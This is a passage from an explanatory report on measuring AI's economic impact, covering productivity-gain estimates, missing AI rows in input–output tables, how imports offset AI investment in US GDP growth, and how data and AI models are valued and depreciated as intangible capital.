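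The least certain input is probably the 23%. It comes from research on computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, and is the share of exposed tasks for which American firms would have found AI worth the cost at the time. Using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get cheaper over the decade. Aghion and Bunel estimate that the share would be 50% if computing costs fell by 22% a year, and 80% if they halved every year.

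The two sides also read the evidence on labour savings differently. Acemoglu's figure of 27% averages an experiment with analysts and a study of customer service staff. He leaves out an experiment in which programmers gained 56% because he considers the task too narrow, while Aghion and Bunel include it. All three studies date from 2023, and current models can do far more than the tools they tested. The 27% is therefore likely to be too low for the tasks studied, though it could still be too high for the average task in the economy. Acemoglu emphasises the second point. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, he complained that productivity research concentrates on easy, well-defined tasks. He put the ten-year gain at about 0.55% and said that very large gains from automation would require something close to artificial general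 intelligence.

Other critics object to what the formula omits. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, faults him for setting aside two channels that his own model contains. AI could improve work that machines already do, such as by producing better search results from the same computing budget, and it could create new tasks, as computers created programming. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that new tasks are the real way for AI to complement people, so the dispute over them is about whether AI will create them within the decade. Aghion and Bunel add the automation of research, which could raise growth for longer than a one-off cost saving. Their estimate of 0.68 points excludes this effect, so they say it may be a lower bound.

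They also say it could be too high because a few large firms dominate the supply of data and computing power. Weak competition is also a problem for Hulten's theorem. If an AI provider charges far above its costs, customers use less AI than would be efficient, and Hulten's formula misses the gain from any later increase in use.

In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) project gains for 65 American industries and combine them in a model of the whole economy. They estimate that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth. They also test for a Baumol effect, in which industries that improve quickly become cheaper and shrink as a share of spending, so their further progress adds less to overall growth. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that this effect reduced cumulative American productivity growth by 20 percentage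 points between 1948 and 2014. For AI, Filippucci and colleagues find that the effect is small if buyers switch readily between industries' products or if workers and capital can move freely.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated the gain at 0.7 to 1.8 points a year based on records of how people use Claude. According to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic's calculation uses the same task-based framework as Acemoglu's. People presumably use Claude for the tasks where it helps most, so the records may overstate the saving on an average task.

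All of these figures rest on judgments about which tasks AI can do, because there is no record of which industries bought AI.

### Why agencies cannot do this yet

To repeat the 1,000-unit calculation for a real country, an agency would need an AI row, showing who buys AI, and an AI column, showing what AI firms buy. Highfill and colleagues warn that new government surveys to separate AI from other products would take many years to set up and produce usable data.

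Without separate entries for AI, input–output tables count it inside broader categories, and the resulting error can be calculated. Suppose the statisticians of the invented economy merged AI with software and knew only that AI made up 20 of the combined 120 in sales. They would have to assume that each customer's purchases were one-sixth AI. The rest of the economy buys 65 from the merged industry, so they would conclude that it buys 10.8 of AI directly, when the true figure is 5. They would estimate that 11.7 of AI ends up in its products, directly and indirectly, when the true figure is 10.9. The merged table therefore gives a tolerable estimate of where AI finally goes but a badly misleading one of who uses it. In real tables AI is also mixed in with chips, research and data services, and the errors could be much larger.

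The tables are old by the time they appear. BEA's most detailed ones separate about 400 industries and come out every five years, according to the textbook chapter *Appendix D*. BEA (2023) announced that the detailed table for 2017 would come out in September 2023. If the table for 2022 takes as long, it will arrive in 2028. IMPLAN, a company that sells economic models, uses each detailed table as the base for the following five years of its annual models, according to its note *2017 BEA Benchmark I-O Tables Incorporated*. BEA updates its less detailed tables every September.

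International tables are published no faster. According to *Two Types of Tertiarization*, the OECD's 2025 release covers 50 industries and stops at 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. Fewer than 4% of American businesses were using AI in 2023, according to the Census Bureau figure that Highfill and colleagues cite, compared with about 21% in 2026. In February 2026, the newsletter of the International Input-Output Association (IIOA, 2026) announced new tables for China's provinces that cover 2018 and 2020.

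The table's age would matter less if the coefficients were stable, as the method assumes. That assumption is reasonable for steel in cars over a few years, but not for AI. If the rest of the economy tripled its direct purchases of AI from 5 to 15 while its other coefficients stayed the same, a dollar of its products would embody about 2.2 cents of AI, but an economist using last year's table would still calculate 1.14 cents.

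Price changes can also distort the coefficients. In Leontief's theory, a coefficient is a physical requirement, such as the tonnes of coal needed to make a tonne of steel, but statisticians estimate coefficients from monetary values. If the price of AI halves and software firms use as much of it as before, their AI coefficient drops from 0.10 to 0.05, making it look as though they need less AI.

### Attempts in 2025 and 2026

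No official input–output table has a row for AI. The closest is a small table by Highfill and colleagues, which uses hypothetical numbers for their example of a $25 code generator. Researchers with real data have found ways to work around the missing row.

One way to trace AI through input–output tables is to add an AI industry to a model. *Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025), a World Trade Organization staff paper, uses a model of world trade in which industries buy from one another and firms can move tasks from workers to "AI services". It runs four scenarios that differ in how far less-prepared economies catch up. AI has customers and suppliers in the model, like any other industry, but the scenarios determine how much firms buy from it. The model can therefore show what would follow if firms bought a given amount of AI, but not how much they do buy.

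BEA itself has regrouped industries that it already measures. Its production account, compiled with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, combines each industry's output and intermediate inputs with data on its labour and capital. The April 2026 edition, *Integrated BEA-BLS Industry-Level Production Account, 1997–2024*, includes an analysis of how "AI-related industries" performed as AI expanded. A BEA blog post from June (BEA, 2026) uses the same framework to list the inputs to AI software, from servers and data scientists to electricity and semiconductors. An AI column would hold this information, but the industries in the account also make many non-AI products, and the account does not show who buys the AI.

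A third approach is to look for AI's effects among its buyers. In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) compare American industries by how intensively they use AI. They find that more AI-intensive industries charge lower prices, and that lower labour and material costs account for some of the difference. This is what one would expect if AI were passing through the economy as it does in the 1,000-unit example. However, this is only an association, and industries that adopted AI early may differ from the others in ways that would have lowered their prices anyway.

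## AI investment and imports in GDP growth

National accounts show what companies buy to provide AI, but not who buys AI. When a cloud company sets up a data centre, national accountants record the building, servers and software as investment because the company will use them for more than a year. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* quotes this test from BEA's handbook. Companies have to build data centres before they can sell computing from them, so AI first appeared in GDP growth as investment, and most estimates of its share of American growth start with that investment.

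Those estimates range from roughly zero to 92%. They cover different periods, but much of the spread arises because only some analysts subtract imports.

### Subtracting imports

Suppose a cloud company pays $100 for a server, and $75 of that pays for chips, parts and assembly abroad.

| | Effect on GDP |
|---|---|
| Investment | +100 |
| Imports | −75 |
| GDP | +25 |

As with the bakery's imported flour, the $75 of foreign content adds nothing to GDP and takes nothing away.

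GDP accounts subtract imported AI equipment as imports but also count it as investment, or as inventories if it is still in a warehouse, so the two entries cancel. People often overlook the second entry and read the import line as a loss. Коммерсантъ's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, makes this mistake in its headline, which says the imports lowered growth. It cites analysts at the firm Euler who calculated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off American growth in the third quarter of 2026. The opposite mistake, reporting the investment and ignoring the imports, is more common and makes AI look like the main driver of economic growth.

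Economists calculate a category's contribution to GDP growth by multiplying its share of GDP by its growth rate. If investment in computers is 1% of GDP and grows at an annual rate of 40%, it contributes 0.4 percentage points. If imported computers worth 0.75% of GDP grow at the same rate, they subtract 0.3 points, and the net contribution is 0.1 points.

### Three answers for 2025

Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software was only 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). Without that investment, growth would have been 0.1% at an annual rate. Furman did not subtract imports, and the two categories include much that is unrelated to AI, such as photocopiers and medical instruments.

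The percentage was so high partly because growth was so low. GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and grew at 3.8% in the second. When GDP grows but some contributions are negative, the positive contributions' shares of growth add up to more than 100%. Suppose GDP grows by 2% because consumption adds 1.5 points, technology investment adds 1.5, and imports subtract 1. It is then arithmetically correct to say that consumption and technology investment each account for 75% of growth.

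Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy started from the same kind of investment and subtracted technology imports. In the first quarter of 2025, American investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 104%, while computer imports grew at 236%. Technology investment contributed more than 1 point to GDP growth that quarter before the subtraction and about 0.3 points after it. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They put the average at around 20% of growth over the nine months, although their rounded figures (1.1 points out of 7.5) imply about 15%. Consumer spending contributed more in every quarter, at 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points. The investment research firm Evercore ISI reached similar results for the first half of the year, and calculated that technology investment's share of growth would have been 70% without the import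 adjustment.

The Bank of Italy economists also used the production approach, adding up the growth in value added of three industries: computer and electronics manufacturing, data processing and internet publishing, and computer systems design. Together these industries contributed 0.48 percentage points in the first quarter and 0.69 in the second, or about 40% of growth in the first half of the year. Computer systems design accounted for more than half of the second-quarter contribution.

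The two methods disagree because they count different activities. If a data centre that opened in 2024 sells computing to a German company in 2025, the sale raises value added in 2025 without new investment. The same is true when a household pays for a chatbot subscription. The production approach also needs no import adjustment, because value added excludes whatever an industry buys from abroad.

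However, this approach probably overstates AI's contribution, as Carpinelli and colleagues acknowledge, because the three industries also do a great deal of ordinary IT work. Part of their growth may also come at the expense of customers, such as banks, whose value added falls when they rent computing. On the other hand, the approach leaves out data-centre builders, whom an investment measure that included construction would capture.

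### The figures for 2026

Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve extended the investment approach to 2026. They add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjust for trade in computers and parts. They calculate each category's contribution by multiplying its share of GDP in the previous quarter by its inflation-adjusted growth, then by four to get an annual rate. A small second term corrects for compounding.

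Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that in the last quarter of 2025, the four kinds of spending contributed 0.75 percentage points to growth, but net imports of computer equipment subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, AI contributed 0.73 points of the economy's 2.1% growth, after subtracting 0.45 for net imports.

Timing may explain part of the jump from 0.14 to 0.73. A server that arrives in December and goes into a data centre in February counts as an import in the fourth quarter and as fixed investment in the first. GDP is still correct, because accountants record the server as inventory in between. But an economist who subtracts imports from fixed investment will get a figure that is too low for the fourth quarter and too high for the first.

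The import adjustment is also approximate. Soto and colleagues want to subtract only the imported computers that businesses buy, but BEA's tables do not separate these from the ones consumers buy. The researchers therefore multiply computer imports by capital goods' share of all capital and consumer goods imports. If America imports $300 of capital goods and $200 of consumer goods, they count 60% of computer imports as business purchases. Businesses buy nearly all servers, however, so during a server boom this method probably subtracts too little and overstates AI's contribution.

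Other choices have uncertain effects. Soto and colleagues warn that power facilities include electrical works for factories and utilities unrelated to AI. They leave out communications equipment because it includes mobile phone networks, although data centres use a lot of it. They also subtract only computer imports. But Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed found, according to Axios, that computer hardware made up about half of America's AI-related imports in 2025. The rest included cooling systems, electrical equipment and networking gear.

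The most recent decomposition for the third quarter of 2026 is by the economist Menzie Chinn. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised estimated growth in that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%, mainly because of higher investment and consumer spending. Chinn then recalculated AI's contribution in a blog post, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). The new data raised both AI-related investment and AI-related imports, and their contributions were about equal in size, so they almost cancelled. He compares investment in computers and software with imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors, and leaves out data-centre construction, most of which is domestic work. His August post, Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), described the net effect as roughly zero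 in every quarter except the second of 2026.

The bank ING gives a much higher figure. Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, calculated AI's share of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026 in three ways. All information processing equipment, software and data-centre construction together accounted for 50.2% of growth. Computers and software alone accounted for 44%. Subtracting net imports of computers and semiconductors lowered the share to 36%, and Knightley concludes that AI accounts for about a third.

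Knightley's 36% and Chinn's near-zero are both net of imports. Knightley's figure covers a full year ending in the one quarter that Chinn considers an exception. Knightley also offsets imports with exports of chips and computers, whereas Chinn only subtracts imports. They also handle prices differently. Knightley converts imports into real terms with a producer price index for electronic components. If spending on imports rises by 50%, real imports rise by 25% if the index rises by 20%, but by only 7% if it rises by 40%. A price index that rises faster than import prices would therefore make AI's net contribution look too large.

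Econbrowser's *AI Related Imports Flattens Out, Investment Decelerates* (2026) warns against simply adding the inflation-adjusted series for these categories, because computer import prices had risen about 15% faster than software prices over the previous year.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Imports subtracted | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, in Lichtenberg | First half of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software | None | 92% |
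| Carpinelli and colleagues, spending | First three quarters of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software | Computers | 15–20% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues, value added | First half of 2025 | Three technology industries | Not needed | About 40% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, data centres, power | Part of net computer imports | About 35% |
| Knightley, gross | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers, software | None | 44% |
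| Knightley, net | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers, software | Computers and chips, less exports | 36% |
| Chinn, in Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Computers, software | Computers and chips | About zero |

In 2025, J.P. Morgan put the contribution of AI-related capital spending to GDP growth at 1.1 percentage points, and Morgan Stanley's wealth management arm put that of data-centre spending at about 1 point. Both are close to what Carpinelli and colleagues found before they subtracted imports. Oxford Economics' estimate for the whole of 2025, in its *US AI Tracker* (2026), is 0.4 points, which is near Carpinelli and colleagues' net figures. Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI investment will add 0.2 points to GDP growth in 2027 if semiconductors are left out and 0.6 points if they are included, according to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in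 2027* (2026). It gives both figures because it thinks the official investment statistics undercount chips.

### Chips that the accounts may miss

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, is American, but factories in Asia make its chips, and much of the assembly into servers takes place in countries such as Mexico. When a server enters the United States, its price includes what Nvidia earned for the design. Suppose that $40 of the $75 of imports in the earlier example went to Nvidia. The foreign content of the server is then only $35, and American businesses produced $65 of its value. GDP rises by $65 only if accountants record the $40 as an American export, such as a sale of design services to the foreign manufacturer. Otherwise it rises by only $25.

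*The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics*, by the research group Epoch AI, concludes that the US national accounts miss most of Nvidia's value added. Epoch AI checked the entries where the money could plausibly appear and found it in none of them. GDP does include Nvidia's research spending, as own-account investment valued at cost, so the missing amount is mostly what the chips earn above that cost. The same gap arises when a Taiwanese factory ships a server with Nvidia chips to a data centre in Japan. The server never passes through American customs, so Nvidia's share of the price enters US GDP only if someone records an export of services.

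A second possible error concerns chips that a data-centre owner buys separately. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that statisticians may misclassify some AI servers as intermediate inputs, because companies buy them under confidential long-term contracts and customs data do not separate them cleanly from other computer equipment. The effect on GDP can be large. Suppose a cloud company imports $75 of chips and pays an American firm $25 to install them. If statisticians count the full $100 as investment and subtract the $75 of imports, GDP rises by $25. If they treat the chips as an intermediate input, they count only $25 of investment but still subtract $75 of imports, so GDP falls by $50.

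*AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports an estimate by Goldman's analysts that AI had raised American output by $160 billion since 2022, or about 0.7% of GDP, while official GDP had captured only $45 billion. The analysts started from companies' revenues and subtracted price increases, imported inputs and foreign sales of equipment made abroad. They attribute the gap to BEA's practice of treating semiconductors as intermediate inputs, which enter GDP only when someone buys the finished product. That practice is correct for a chip inside a laptop or a complete server, because the machine's price already includes the chip's. It causes an undercount only when a company buys chips separately and installs them itself, so the $115 billion gap depends heavily on how common such purchases are.

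GDP figures also depend on where companies book their profits. If an American chip designer transfers its patents to an Irish subsidiary and a foreign manufacturer pays royalties to that subsidiary, the payments add to Irish GDP even though the engineers work in California. Large cloud companies also charge their own foreign subsidiaries for services, and Carpinelli and colleagues say it is unclear how these internal prices affect the revenue and profit they report in the United States. All three problems would tend to make official figures understate AI's contribution, but nobody has a reliable estimate of their combined size.

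### If the boom had not happened

Even a perfect decomposition of GDP growth would not show how much poorer the country would be without AI investment, because that depends on how the money, builders and electricity would otherwise have been used. When Furman published the 92% figure, he reasoned that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries would have grown faster, perhaps making up about half of what AI had contributed.

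*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, November 2026) estimated the effect of the AI buildout on GDP and unemployment using FRB/US, a model of the American economy that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. Furman measured the buildout as spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment above its 2015–2022 trend, which had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75% of it was imported, with shares of about 90% for computers and 80% for communications equipment, but only 10% for construction. In the model, GDP was about 0.3% higher and unemployment about 0.1 points lower than they would have been without the buildout.

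The 0.3% is close to the part of the spending that stayed in the country, which is a quarter of 1.3%. The spending also raised incomes, which led to more spending, but in the model the Federal Reserve responds to a stronger economy with higher interest rates, which hold back housing and other investment.

The extra 0.3% built up over more than two years, so it added little more than 0.1 points a year to growth, far below the 0.73 points that Soto and colleagues found for early 2026. Furman's figure leaves out software and counts only spending above trend, whereas Soto and colleagues count all growth in each category. He also leaves out any productivity gains from using AI.

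There are signs that AI investment has displaced other projects. Furman calculates that private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Factory construction fell by 22% over the past year, and office and warehouse construction each fell by 13%. EconoTimes' *AI boom has yet to widen US current account deficit* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that total investment averaged 21.5% of GDP from 2023 to early 2026 and that the AI boom had not materially widened the current account deficit. If AI spending had only added to other investment, total investment and borrowing from abroad would probably have risen. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) thinks competition for construction workers and computer chips is now squeezing out other projects more than interest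 rates are.

The displaced projects can add more to GDP per dollar than AI investment does, because America imports little of what goes into a warehouse. Furman's import shares imply that $100 of servers and other AI equipment and buildings adds about $25 to GDP, while $100 of warehouse construction adds about $90. If that $100 of AI spending causes developers to cancel $28 of warehouses, GDP does not rise. However, some of the decline in other construction has separate causes. Knightley attributes the fall in factory building to the end of a wave of semiconductor plants that a 2022 subsidy law had encouraged, and the weakness in housing to high mortgage rates.

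AI has also raised consumption in a way that no decomposition labels as AI. Share prices of technology companies have soared, and households that own the shares spend some of their gains. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate by Bigot and Espic that higher share prices accounted for about half of the 2% growth in American consumption in 2025, based on households spending about 2.7 cents of each extra dollar of share wealth. Not all of the rise in share prices came from AI. When Furman adds the AI-related rise to his simulation, the boost to GDP doubles to 0.6%, and the fall in unemployment grows to 0.3 percentage points.

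Furman uses the same model to estimate roughly what would happen if the boom ended. Losing both the data-centre spending and the share-price gains would cut growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, well short of a recession. Chinn also expects growth to stay positive, since imports would fall along with investment, but he warns that a disorderly fall in share prices could make companies and households cut back on much more than AI.

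## Models, data and reorganised work as intangible capital

Chips and data centres are only part of what companies spend on AI. Developers pay researchers to train models, and firms that buy AI pay staff to collect data, learn the tools and change how they work. Much of this spending brings returns over several years, but national accountants treat some of it as investment and the rest as a running cost. Economists use the term intangible capital for long-lived productive assets without physical form, and model capital for a trained model that earns money over several periods.

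Suppose an insurer prepares for AI by paying its staff $10 million to write a program that estimates repair costs, $10 million to build a library of labelled photographs of damaged cars, and $10 million to retrain claims handlers and redesign their work. The effect on GDP depends on which list of assets national accountants use.

| $ million | Current US accounts | 2025 international standard | Wider list of Corrado, Hulten and Sichel |
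|---|---|---|---|
| Repair-cost program | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Photograph library | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Retraining and redesign | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Added to GDP | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The insurer pays the same wages in every column, so each asset that accountants recognise adds to its surplus, just as the application did for the telecommunications company that built it.

### From software to data

The list of intangible assets counted as capital has grown with each revision of the national accounts. The US accounts added software in the late 1990s and research and development (R&D) in 2013. The 2008 edition of the System of National Accounts treats databases oddly. If a firm builds a database to sell, accountants value it at its market price, which includes the value of the information in it. If the firm builds the same database for its own use, they count the cost of formatting the data but not the cost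 of collecting them. In *Valuing the U.S. Data Economy Using Machine Learning and Online Job Postings*, Santiago Calderón and Rassier (2022) trace the rule to a group of statisticians who feared that counting the information would "open the door to the capitalization of knowledge".

The UN Statistical Commission adopted the 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts in March 2025. It counts data that an organisation produces for its own use as an asset if they are digital records that the organisation will use repeatedly for more than a year. Payroll records used only to pay staff do not qualify, but they can if the company also keeps and organises them to plan future pay. Analysing data does not count as producing them.

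The new edition lists AI under software. Fonteneau and colleagues report that a task team proposed recording the cost of producing training data under data, and treating data services that a model needs continuously as intermediate inputs. Under these rules, if a developer spends $1 billion on a model, including $150 million on collecting and labelling examples, $850 million counts as AI software and $150 million as data. Some countries may not publish the AI figure, which Strassner's *AI, Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts* presents as optional.

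The United Nations wants countries to adopt the new standard in 2029 or 2030. According to the IMF's *SNA and BPM Implementation Plan* (2026), each country's timetable depends on its staff, its systems, and the timing of its censuses and survey redesigns. Canada has worked on estimates of data assets since 2019, according to the ISI World Statistics Congress' *Recording estimates of data assets at Statistics Canada* (2025).

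### Valuing an asset that nobody sells

Nobody buys the insurer's photograph library, so accountants value it at cost, as they do software that a firm writes for itself. They add up the pay of the people who made it, the goods and services they used up, and an allowance for the equipment and a normal profit. Santiago Calderón (2026), in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, uses this method to estimate American investment in data. For each occupation in each industry, the BEA economist multiplies the number of employees by their average wage and by an involvement rate, the share of their work that goes into making data assets. The sum over occupations is then scaled up to cover other costs:

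investment = α × sum over occupations of (employees × wage × involvement rate)

The factor α is the ratio of total sales to labour costs in data processing and computer programming, two industries that do similar work, averaged over ten years. If the insurer employs ten database administrators at $100,000 each and their involvement rate is 60%, then $600,000 of their pay counts as spending on data. If α were 2, the insurer's investment would be $1.2 million.

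The involvement rates come mainly from the share of job advertisements that mention skills such as digitisation or database management. They range from 90% for data entry keyers to 10% for software developers, with data scientists at 40% and accountants at 30%. Santiago Calderón lowers the rates to avoid counting research and software twice. For example, a rate of 40% becomes 32% if a fifth of the occupation's members mainly do research.

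On this method, American organisations invested $205 billion in data in 1997 and $875 billion in 2024, of the same order as their spending on software or R&D. But the level is very uncertain. Santiago Calderón and Rassier estimated in 2022 that American businesses invested $186 billion in 2021, less than the 2026 estimate for 1997. The 2026 estimate includes government, but that cannot explain such a large gap. It also leaves out data analysis, which should have made it smaller than the 2022 estimate. One probable cause of the gap is that the 2022 method multiplied the share of job advertisements that mention data skills by an estimate of how much time such workers spend on data, while the 2026 method uses the share alone.

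Counting data as capital changes GDP growth much less than it changes the level of investment. Average growth from 2002 to 2024 rises only from 2.14% a year to 2.21%, because investment in data was already large in 2002 and so raises GDP at both ends of the period. *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S* (Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner, 2026) finds that data increase the contribution of information technology capital to GDP growth by about a third. According to BEA's *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset*, measured total factor productivity grows slightly more slowly because the accounts gain more capital input than output. Some of the growth previously attributed to productivity therefore came from uncounted data.

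Valuing assets at cost ignores what they earn, so a developer that spends $1 billion on a model nobody uses adds as much to measured investment as one that spends $1 billion on a model that earns $5 billion. Fonteneau and colleagues therefore expect the method to produce conservative figures for AI. They also report that statisticians disagree about how large a mark-up to add to costs.

### What is left of a $1 billion model

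Investment is a flow, but productivity statistics also need the stock of capital that firms have at their disposal. Accountants estimate the stock with the perpetual inventory method, which carries forward last year's stock, deducts depreciation and adds new investment:

K(t) = (1 − d)K(t−1) + I(t)

K is the stock at the end of a year, I is investment during the year, and d is the share of its value that an asset loses each year. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model in year 1 and nothing afterwards.

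| End of year | Stock at d = 30% ($ million) | Stock at d = 70% ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 700 | 300 |
| 3 | 490 | 90 |
| 4 | 343 | 27 |
| 5 | 240 | 8 |

GDP in year 1 is the same at either rate, because GDP does not deduct depreciation. The capital stock, however, grows more slowly at the higher rate. If the developer builds a new $1 billion model every year, depreciation on the existing models in year 5 is $760 million at the 30% rate, so the new model adds $240 million to the stock. At the 70% rate, depreciation is $992 million and the stock grows by only $8 million.

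The depreciation rate also determines how much a model has to earn. If investors want a 10% return, a $1 billion model must bring in, after running costs, about $400 million in a year at the 30% rate and $800 million at the 70% rate.

BEA's usual depreciation rate for software that firms write for themselves is 33%, and Santiago Calderón uses the same rate for data. The rate comes from dividing a standard multiplier of 1.65 by an assumed service life of five years. It was not designed for AI models, which go out of date much faster than payroll programs.

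### How fast models lose value

A model consists of fixed numbers, called weights, so it does not wear out and will answer a question the same way years after its release. It loses value only because better models arrive. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026, revised in December) estimates how quickly this happens.

The economists used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from almost every major AI company. From archived copies of its web pages, they reconstructed weekly sales of 358 model versions from February 2024 to October 2026. They multiplied each version's tokens by its posted price to get its revenue, then calculated its share of the marketplace's total revenue. The economists measured each version's decline from the fourth week after it first appeared, because customers are still connecting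 to a new version in its first weeks.

A frontier version, one among the most capable tenth of models on sale at its release, typically lost half its revenue share within 12 weeks and about 96% within a year. At that rate, a $1 billion model would be worth $40 million after a year. Newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily the economists assumed customers would substitute one of a developer's models for another. Price cuts accounted for almost none of the loss. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of the marketplace's paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

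However, a version's market share can fall without its revenue falling. Suppose a version earns $10 million in a market of $100 million, and a year later still earns $10 million in a market of $1.2 billion. Its share has fallen by 92%, from 10% to 0.8%, but its owner is no worse off. Something close to this happened on OpenRouter, where the typical frontier version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than at the start. Zhang and colleagues argue that the share is still the right measure of depreciation. National accountants define depreciation as the difference in value between older and newer assets on sale at the same date, and they record a rise in the value of all assets of a kind as a holding gain, which is not part of GDP. Revenue would matter more to an investor who wants to know whether the model will repay its cost. Zhang and colleagues estimate that revenue falls by 67%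 to 78% in the first year if the market grows only as fast as the sales of the largest developers.

OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily. Companies with negotiated contracts and models built into their systems probably switch more slowly. Even on OpenRouter, the rate depends on the type of work. A frontier version's share halves in nine weeks in programming and in about seven months in role-play, and it does not fall at all in translation. Half of the classified traffic is programming, so the average mostly reflects programming.

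The usual accounting method would give a lower depreciation rate. It would be based on how long developers keep a model on sale, and Zhang and colleagues find that the median is 16 months. Applying the 1.65 multiplier to that life gives a loss of about 71% in the first year. The economists consider this too low because developers keep models available long after most customers have left. By the time a developer announces a model's retirement, the model typically has 2.5% of its peak share.

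Part of what a developer spends on a model outlasts the model, because its researchers learn methods, collect data and build software that they will use for the next one. Zhang and colleagues estimate how fast this know-how loses value from how quickly competitors catch up with a developer that takes the lead. Their rates imply a loss of roughly 40% to 50% a year. If half of the $1 billion bought know-how and half bought the model itself, between $270 million and $320 million would remain after a year, close to the amount in the table's 70% column. No developer publishes the real split. If all development spending went into models that others soon overtake, only a fifth to a quarter of what two leading developers spent in 2025 would count as net investment. If half of it did, the share would be about two fifths.

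### Training, management and the wider list

The 2025 standard still excludes the insurer's retraining and redesign. In papers from 2005 and 2009, Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel argued for including such spending, because any use of resources that reduces consumption now to increase it later is investment. They divided intangible assets into three groups: computerised information, such as software and databases; innovative property, such as R&D and design; and economic competencies, such as brands, staff training and the organisation of work. They estimated that American statistics for 2003 left out as much as $800 billion of business investment.

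Statisticians have since added some of what was missing. *Data, Intangible Capital, and Productivity*, a study of nine European countries, concludes that about half of intangible capital is essentially data capital, so the new standard should bring in part of the wider list as data. The same work could also be counted twice, for example once as market research and again as data.

Training and reorganisation are harder to count as capital because a company rarely has a bill for them. Managers who spend a month deciding which claims a chatbot should handle receive their ordinary salaries, with no separate record of the cost. Corrado, Hulten and Sichel assumed that managers spend a fifth of their time improving the organisation, but they had little evidence for that proportion, and managers at a company adopting AI could easily spend more.

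### The OECD's estimate for Europe

Fonteneau and colleagues try to count AI investment in this wider sense for the 27 EU countries. They multiply total spending on each kind of asset by an AI-intensity coefficient, an estimate of the share that concerns AI. The assets fall into four groups.

| Group | What it includes | Basis for AI's share | AI investment in 2023 (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
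| Skills | Pay of IT specialists and university teachers, company training | University places and courses in AI, AI patents | 105 |
| Data and equipment | Computers, software, databases, telecommunications equipment | AI patents relative to IT patents | 95 |
| R&D | Research by firms and public bodies | AI's share of patents and of scientific publications | 33 |
| Other intangible assets | Organisation, brands, design | AI's share of patents | 23 |

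In Germany, for example, the number of AI patents is 20.5% of the number of IT patents, so the economists count 20.5% of German investment in software and databases as AI, or €6.1 billion. The OECD total for the EU is €257 billion, 73% of it from private organisations. Varying the coefficients gives a range of €220 billion to €294 billion. An earlier estimate by the European Commission's research centre, for 2020, was between €12.7 billion and €16 billion. The OECD figure is at least 16 times as large, partly because it is for a later year but largely because it counts many more kinds of spending.

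The coefficients are the main weak point. The economists define AI patents and IT patents separately, and Lithuania has a third more AI patents than IT patents, so the method attributes to AI a third more software investment than Lithuania made. Slovakia, Slovenia and Romania had no AI patents, so their AI software investment comes out as zero, although companies there can buy AI from abroad. Romania's IT specialists count as 57% AI because the country has many university places in courses with AI content. Averaging the patent data with other indicators lowers the EU total by only 6%, but it raises Romania's by 77% and lowers Greece's by 35%. The patents date from 2021 and the data on university places from 2020–21, so the estimates for 2023 don't reflect the generative AI tools that appeared in between.

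Another problem is that the economists count all the pay they attribute to AI as investment, including pay for routine maintenance. IT specialists' pay makes up 39% of the €257 billion. National accountants also use programmers' pay to value the software that firms write for themselves, so the same salary can be counted twice, once under skills and again under software. Fonteneau and colleagues describe their figures as broad estimates, and they are best read as a rough guide to where AI-related spending might be.

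### The productivity J-curve

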